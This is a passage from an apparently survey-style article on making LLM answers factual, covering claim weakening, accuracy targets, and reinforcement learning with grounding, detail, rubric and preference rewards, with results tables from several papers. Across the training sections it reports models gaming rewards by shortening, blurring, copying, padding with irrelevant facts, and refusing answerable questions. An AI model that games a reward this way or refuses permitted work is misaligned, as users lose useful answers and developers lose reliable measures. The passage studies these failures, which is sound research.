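A more recent method works on whole paragraphs and doesn't need 100 samples. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have a model split its answer into claims and assign a confidence to each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the confidence threshold. The paper's example is Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The vaguer claim that the telescope had taken such pictures would have been true.

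To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues measured how much information each edited answer kept. They used the Wikidata database to count the people who fit a claim. A claim's score is the number of bits of information it gives divided by the number needed to single out one person. Out of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so the two claims score 0.39 and 0.28.

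For all five models tested, weakening claims led to fewer errors than deleting them when the methods kept the same amount of information. The average error rate was 10% to 36% lower, depending on the model and the set of questions. Most of this benefit seems to come from allowing weaker claims. Asking a model to revise each doubtful claim, without first writing a series of versions, did almost as well and was slightly better in one of the ten comparisons. Human and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

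Goren and colleagues show how to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays close to a target with high probability, again assuming that new questions resemble the calibration set. Like the other guarantees, theirs doesn't set a minimum for how much the answer tells the reader. A claim that the model is confidently wrong about will also pass unchanged.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

All these methods edit an answer after a model has written it. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write the right amount from the start. The user asks for a biography and specifies what share of its facts should be correct, such as 90%.

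The training data came from the model's own answers. Mistral-7B wrote a biography, GPT-4 split it into facts, and Mistral estimated the chance that each fact was true. If the biography fell short of the target accuracy when checked against Wikipedia, the researchers removed facts one at a time, least certain first, until the rest met it. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for ten targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

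The method was meant to remove as little as possible, but it always deletes the facts the model is least sure of first. If the model is most sure of a false fact, the method deletes every true fact before that one. A biography that still missed a target after all the deletions produced no training example, so the model probably saw few cases where the right response was to say almost nothing.

The next table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target.

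| Target | Original model, no target in the prompt | Original model, target in the prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but just stating the target in the prompt didn't. The method still has no statistical guarantee, and a user who asked the trained model for 80% accuracy got it less than one time in five. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the other two, perhaps because it wrote much shorter biographies when asked for complete accuracy.

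It is hard to tell how much information the trained model's biographies kept, because Gong and colleagues define informativeness in two ways. They define it in the introduction as the number of supported facts relative to the length of the text, but in the description of the method as the total number of facts, "whether correct or not". Under the second definition, a model can appear more informative by making things up.

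## Training on grounding scores and rewarding detail

Gong and colleagues deliberately shortened their training biographies by deleting facts until the rest were accurate enough. Training on a grounding score can also shorten answers unintentionally. A developer can use the score to choose which answers a model imitates, to rank pairs of answers, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, and each use can favor answers that say little.

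### How a score becomes a training signal

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. The longest answer makes ten claims, nine of them supported, so its precision is 0.9. The shortest makes two claims, both supported, so its precision is 1.0. A filter that keeps only the most precise answer will select the short one, and training on that answer teaches the model to write more like it.

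A developer can also turn the two answers into a preference pair, with the short one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The pair does not record that accuracy was the reason for the label, so if the better answers are usually shorter, the model can learn to be brief instead.

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and each one gets a grounding score. Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If four answers score 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the first is 0.1 above the average and becomes more likely, even if it has only two claims. The next round starts from a model that writes slightly shorter answers, so answers can end up much shorter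 than any the original model wrote.

Vague answers benefit in the same way, because weakening a claim can only make it more likely to be supported. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's choice of words drifts from the original model's. The penalty slows the change but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Entailment rewards for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary, and the reward was

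reward = (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) − α × drift from the original model

A smaller α gives the model more freedom to change. For comparison, they trained a model in the ordinary way on only the 60% of examples whose summaries passed the classifier. The table shows results for their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

| Training | Entailed, according to the classifier | Supported, according to people | Average length in tokens |
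|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

The reward worked better than the filter, and the summaries got shorter as their classifier scores rose. Summaries from the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

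To see what the training changed, Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries whose classification had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. For example, a summary saying that two astronauts "have landed in Florida" now said that they "have returned to Earth". In another summary, the model kept the arrest of two people but dropped the suspicion of manslaughter. It also changed the dead boy's age from three to four, and the classifier classified the summary as supported.

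Readers didn't seem to miss the lost details. They said that 78.0% of the summaries from the α = 0.1 model contained the important information, compared with 61.6% for ordinary training. This makes sense for one-sentence summaries, where many of the lost details were minor or invented, but a long answer has more useful detail to lose.

### Shorter answers when a document is the judge

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward for long answers. An answer scored 1 if a reference text supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

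On FACTS Grounding, the share of fully supported answers rose from 35.0% to 82.3% for MiMo-7B and from 47.1% to 82.4% for Qwen3-4B. The average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2 for MiMo-7B and from 8.5 to 4.5 for Qwen3-4B. The test counted a refusal with no claims as correct, so some of the gain could come from refusals.

The penalty for thin answers was probably too small. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of support, a 14-claim answer scores 0.49 on average and a six-claim answer scores 0.74. Even after the full 0.2 penalty, the shorter answer still scores higher, at 0.54.

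In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used the share of sentences supported by retrieved passages as the reward. They tracked how much text the models copied and how many sentences were "vacuous", meaning the question alone supported them. "The song was released" is vacuous if the question is about a song. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

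| Training | Reward | Words | Copied text | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

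With the plain reward, the model learned to copy a few words from the passages and stop. The KL penalty held copying steady but more than doubled refusals. A penalty on copying led the model to refuse almost two thirds of the questions. All four trained models scored higher on the reward than the original model but matched fewer reference answers.

The checker evidently accepted most of the refusals in the row for the copying penalty. For the overall reward to reach 92.0, the refusals must have averaged at least 0.88, even if every other answer had perfect support. A strict entailment check would fail a statement that the passages don't contain the answer.

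### Rewards that pay for refusing

Some reward schemes give points for refusing. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile above 10% confidence. KnowRL, one of the methods retrained for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong one, which raises the threshold to 67%. If a model gets a question right one time in 20, refusing scores 1 and answering scores −0.85 on average. The retrained models collapsed into refusals whenever the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training.

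Models seem to learn to refuse faster than they learn to answer correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo, its rate of wrong answers on trivia questions dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy barely changed until later. Refusal also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped recognizing unanswerable questions altogether.

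### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried all three kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had no source text to draw on, and a faster version of VeriScore checked its claims against web search results.

They first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it on the most precise answer to each. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

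The filter may not be the only cause of that drop. The prompt for the ten answers included two worked examples of careful reasoning in which the writer leaves out or blurs uncertain details. In one, about the Haymarket Riot, the writer can't remember whether two or six people died at an earlier demonstration and settles on "multiple casualties". The model was therefore imitating answers written in a style that favors weaker claims when details are uncertain.

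Chen and colleagues next used DPO to train the model on preference pairs. They chose pairs of answers that had a large gap in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer short answers. Precision reached 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims. Matching the lengths prevented the answers from shrinking but didn't keep them useful, as GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

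An independent test of another method found a similar loss of helpfulness. FLAME, published in 2024, ranks answers to factual questions by precision and trains a model on the resulting pairs. Its developers reported that this did not make the model less helpful, as it won 51.2% of comparisons against a model with ordinary training. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training with some components substituted, the model still became more factual, but its win rate was 37.7%.

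#### The reward and its parts

For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used a reward with three terms:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if preferred to the reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is almost the same as precision, and the second rewards detail. For the third, the original Llama model writes its own answer and judges whether that or the answer being scored is better. It is told that it need not focus on factual accuracy. With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much reward as raising precision by about ten percentage points. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

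The developer sets λ and μ, and setting either to zero removes its term. All the trained models in the table started from the filtered model, which had 17.5 supported claims.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
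| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the least popular answers in the table, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. The same reward raised precision by almost 30 points and the number of supported claims by 63%, so it would look excellent if judged by those two measures alone.

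In an extreme case from an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but only its first few words were about Wildes.

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Giving more weight to detail raised the number of supported claims to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

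Their own example of a good answer is still vague in places. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model had invented a figure of more than 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model sensibly wrote only that the emergency department is one of the city's busiest. But it also wrote that the hospital offers "a broad spectrum of medical specialties", which is true of almost any large hospital.

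#### What the added 1 does

Besides preventing division by zero, the 1 in the denominator changes which answers earn the most.

| Supported claims | F ÷ T | F ÷ (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

A single safe claim scores higher than 30 supported claims out of 40 under ordinary precision, but lower with the added 1. This may explain why the number of supported claims rose even when the reward had no separate term for detail, though this is an inference, since Chen and colleagues didn't test the reward without the added 1. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* notes that, at any fixed precision, the term with the added 1 rises with the number of claims.

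But the effect is strong only for short answers. Adding a claim raises the expected value of F ÷ (T + 1) whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above the current value. For an answer with a single, supported claim, that threshold is 50%, while under ordinary precision no further claim could raise the score. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the threshold is 73%, compared with 75% under ordinary precision. The filtered model was already writing roughly 30 claims per answer, and doubling that number without changing precision would raise the term by less than 0.01.

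The added 1 can therefore explain why answers didn't shrink to a sentence or two, but probably not why long answers grew longer. Padding explains that better. When about half of a model's claims are unsupported, adding any claim that is almost certain to be true raises the average, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. Adding such claims increases both precision and the number of supported claims but makes answers less relevant, which is the pattern in the table.

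The separate detail term was also very small. With λ at 0.01 and a natural logarithm, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds 0.002 to the reward. Chen and colleagues give a single result for each reward, so some of the difference between those two rows could be chance.

#### An attempt to repeat the result

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran the method, which it calls FactGRPO, with about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general requests. The reward stayed flat, so this shows only that a tenth of the training isn't enough.

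The same work found that biographies with more supported but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, even when the reward included the relevance term, because the precision term outweighed it. The relevance term seems to have been strong enough in the original training, but it may not be for a developer who copies the formula.

### Counting claims or comparing answers

Wang and colleagues had also noticed in 2025 that their models' answers were becoming evasive, and they tested two alternatives to the penalty for answers with little detail. One divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The other added a bonus if a judge, ignoring accuracy, found the new answer more informative than the original one.

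The claim-count ratio brought back detail late in training, but it led to the lowest accuracy of the options compared on all three long-answer tests. This isn't surprising, because the ratio counts unsupported claims as well as supported ones. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids that problem by counting only supported claims.

The informativeness bonus didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge, though instructed to ignore accuracy, kept preferring the new, shorter answers because the originals contained so many errors. If so, the model was already earning the bonus with short answers, and writing more wouldn't have increased its reward.

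### Rewarding coverage of a list

A reward can also depend on whether an answer contains specific facts. In a follow-up paper, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models write rubrics of required and optional points for each question, and a third model merge them. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points.

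They compared five rewards on Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. "Support" in the table is 1 if every sentence that needs support has it and 0 otherwise. The figures are for FACTS Grounding and average the verdicts of two judge models.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | DeepSeek: fully supported | DeepSeek: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 60% | 37% | 62% |
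| Support | 81% | 43% | 76% | 42% |
| Support, detail and preference | 71% | 55% | 65% | 32% |
| Support and rubric | 61% | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 58% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Rubric | 25% | 85% | 29% | 86% |

Rewarding support alone cut coverage by about 20 points. Rewarding the rubric alone raised coverage, and Qwen's answers grew from about 10 claims to 28, most of them in answers with at least one unsupported sentence. For Qwen, each mixed reward traded some support for coverage. For DeepSeek, weighting support and the rubric equally achieved as much support as rewarding support alone, with far more coverage. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, though a result from one model is weak evidence.

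The third row of the table shows results for the reward by Chen and colleagues, adapted to a setting with documents. The adapted reward did not restore coverage, and for DeepSeek, coverage was lower than with the support-only reward. The adaptation isn't exact, because it replaces precision with the all-or-nothing support score. A model gains 0.05 for several extra supported sentences but loses 1 for a single unsupported one, so the reward provides little incentive to add sentences.

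#### Coverage without precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with rubrics, using coverage as the only reward. The model learned to pad its answers, which became almost four times as long, while the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

Their remedy, FORK, rewards an F-score that combines coverage with this kind of precision. To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge model matches each sentence to the rubric points it helps address. Each point has one credit, split equally among its matching sentences, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. If three sentences say that the drug shortened recovery, each gets a third of a credit. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three would count, so when a model repeats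 a fact, even the first mention may not count as necessary.

The table gives results for medical questions. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's. HealthBench is a separate test that was not used in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
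| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new rubric points added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's summary gives the HealthBench improvement as 22.1% to 74.1%. The 22.1% is for the best coverage-based reward, and the plain coverage reward reached only 7.1%.

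Adding precision clearly fixed the padding, but so did asking a judge which answer was better overall. With a different judge prompt, the preference reward was slightly ahead on HealthBench, 89.4% to 88.6%. FORK's clearer advantage was keeping more of the coverage.

#### A list of what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight of the model's own answers to each question, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and listed the supported facts, leaving out duplicates and unimportant ones. During training, they rewarded the model for the share of the list that it stated correctly, and used a separate small model to score how likely each of the trained model's claims was to be true.

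This rewards a model for stating facts it knows but often leaves out. In their comparisons, rewards based only on FActScore consistently increased precision but reduced coverage, while the combined reward balanced the two best. The list can't include facts that all eight samples missed, so it suits answers from memory better than answers from a document, which can supply the missing facts.

### Crediting sentences instead of answers

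GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the same credit. If an answer has one empty sentence and two good ones, a high reward reinforces all three. Pham and colleagues instead compare each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and the model didn't copy most of it.

Across five test sets, Qwen3.5-9B trained this way wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 2.2, and the share of its own sentences without support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. Vacuous sentences fell from 27.9% to 13.3%. Human annotators, rather than language models, checked 250 answers by a different trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

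The extra sentences raised coverage of the reference answer only slightly, from 45.0% before training to 46.8% after, averaged over all four models and five test sets.

This reward could also favor weak claims. The question about the drug trial already implies that the drug has side effects, so the test for vacuous sentences might reject "Some patients had side effects". But "Recovery was faster with the drug" would probably pass. The credit also rises with the checker's estimate of how likely a sentence is to be supported. By the paper's formula, a sentence with an estimate of 99% earns 0.99, while one at 90% earns 0.85. If the checker gives a higher estimate for "faster" than for "from 9 days to 7", the vaguer sentence earns more.

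Another design gives some other reward only when the evidence supports the response. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trains a medical model that searches for evidence before answering. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the rate of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8% during training. Requiring the evidence to support the justification cut that rate to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. An evasive reply gets no reward because the answer still has to be right. The design works only where someone can check the final answer, and the check that the evidence entails the justification may still miss omitted caveats.

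### Sources, web searches and rubrics

These experiments used different evidence to decide whether a claim was supported, and several of the rewards have little to do with a source.

| Work | Evidence for support during training |
|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | The news article |
| Pham and colleagues | Retrieved passages |
| *MedAgent-R1* | Retrieved medical evidence |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | A document given to the model, or search results hidden from it |
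| Wang and colleagues (2026) | A document for half of the questions, the judge's own knowledge for the rest |
| Chen and colleagues | Web search |
| Li and colleagues | Facts checked against Wikipedia, and a model trained on such checks |
| Ryu and colleagues | The judge's own knowledge, with a rubric for coverage |

The results from web searches and rubrics apply only partly to grounding. A model that answers from memory can avoid errors by leaving out what it doesn't know, but a model with a source can also avoid them by copying from it. The claim counts from Chen and colleagues therefore don't predict how long a source-based answer would be under the same reward. A source-based check would also remove some padding, such as general remarks about immigration law that don't appear in the user's document, but not padding taken from irrelevant parts of the document.

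Rewarding detail can also discourage a model from abstaining when it should, though this risk rarely arises when nearly every question has an answer. If the source doesn't contain the answer, the best reply may be a single sentence saying so, but a reward for supported sentences or covered points encourages the model to write something else. Pham and colleagues found that their model refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and that the judge preferred the original model's refusals in those cases. They suggest adding a separate reward for correct refusals.

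None of these rewards directly measures how specific a supported claim is. A rubric can distinguish "some patients had side effects" from "twelve patients stopped because of nausea" only if it requires the number and the judge enforces that requirement.

Most of the trained models are also small, with at most 11 billion parameters, although Li and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion and the repeat of FLAME used 70 billion. Roit and colleagues found that their smallest model learned the shortcut of writing very short summaries, while the larger ones mostly didn't. But Pham and colleagues saw a 9-billion-parameter model's answers shrink to 14 words. A larger model might be less prone to such shortcuts, or it might learn more effective ones.
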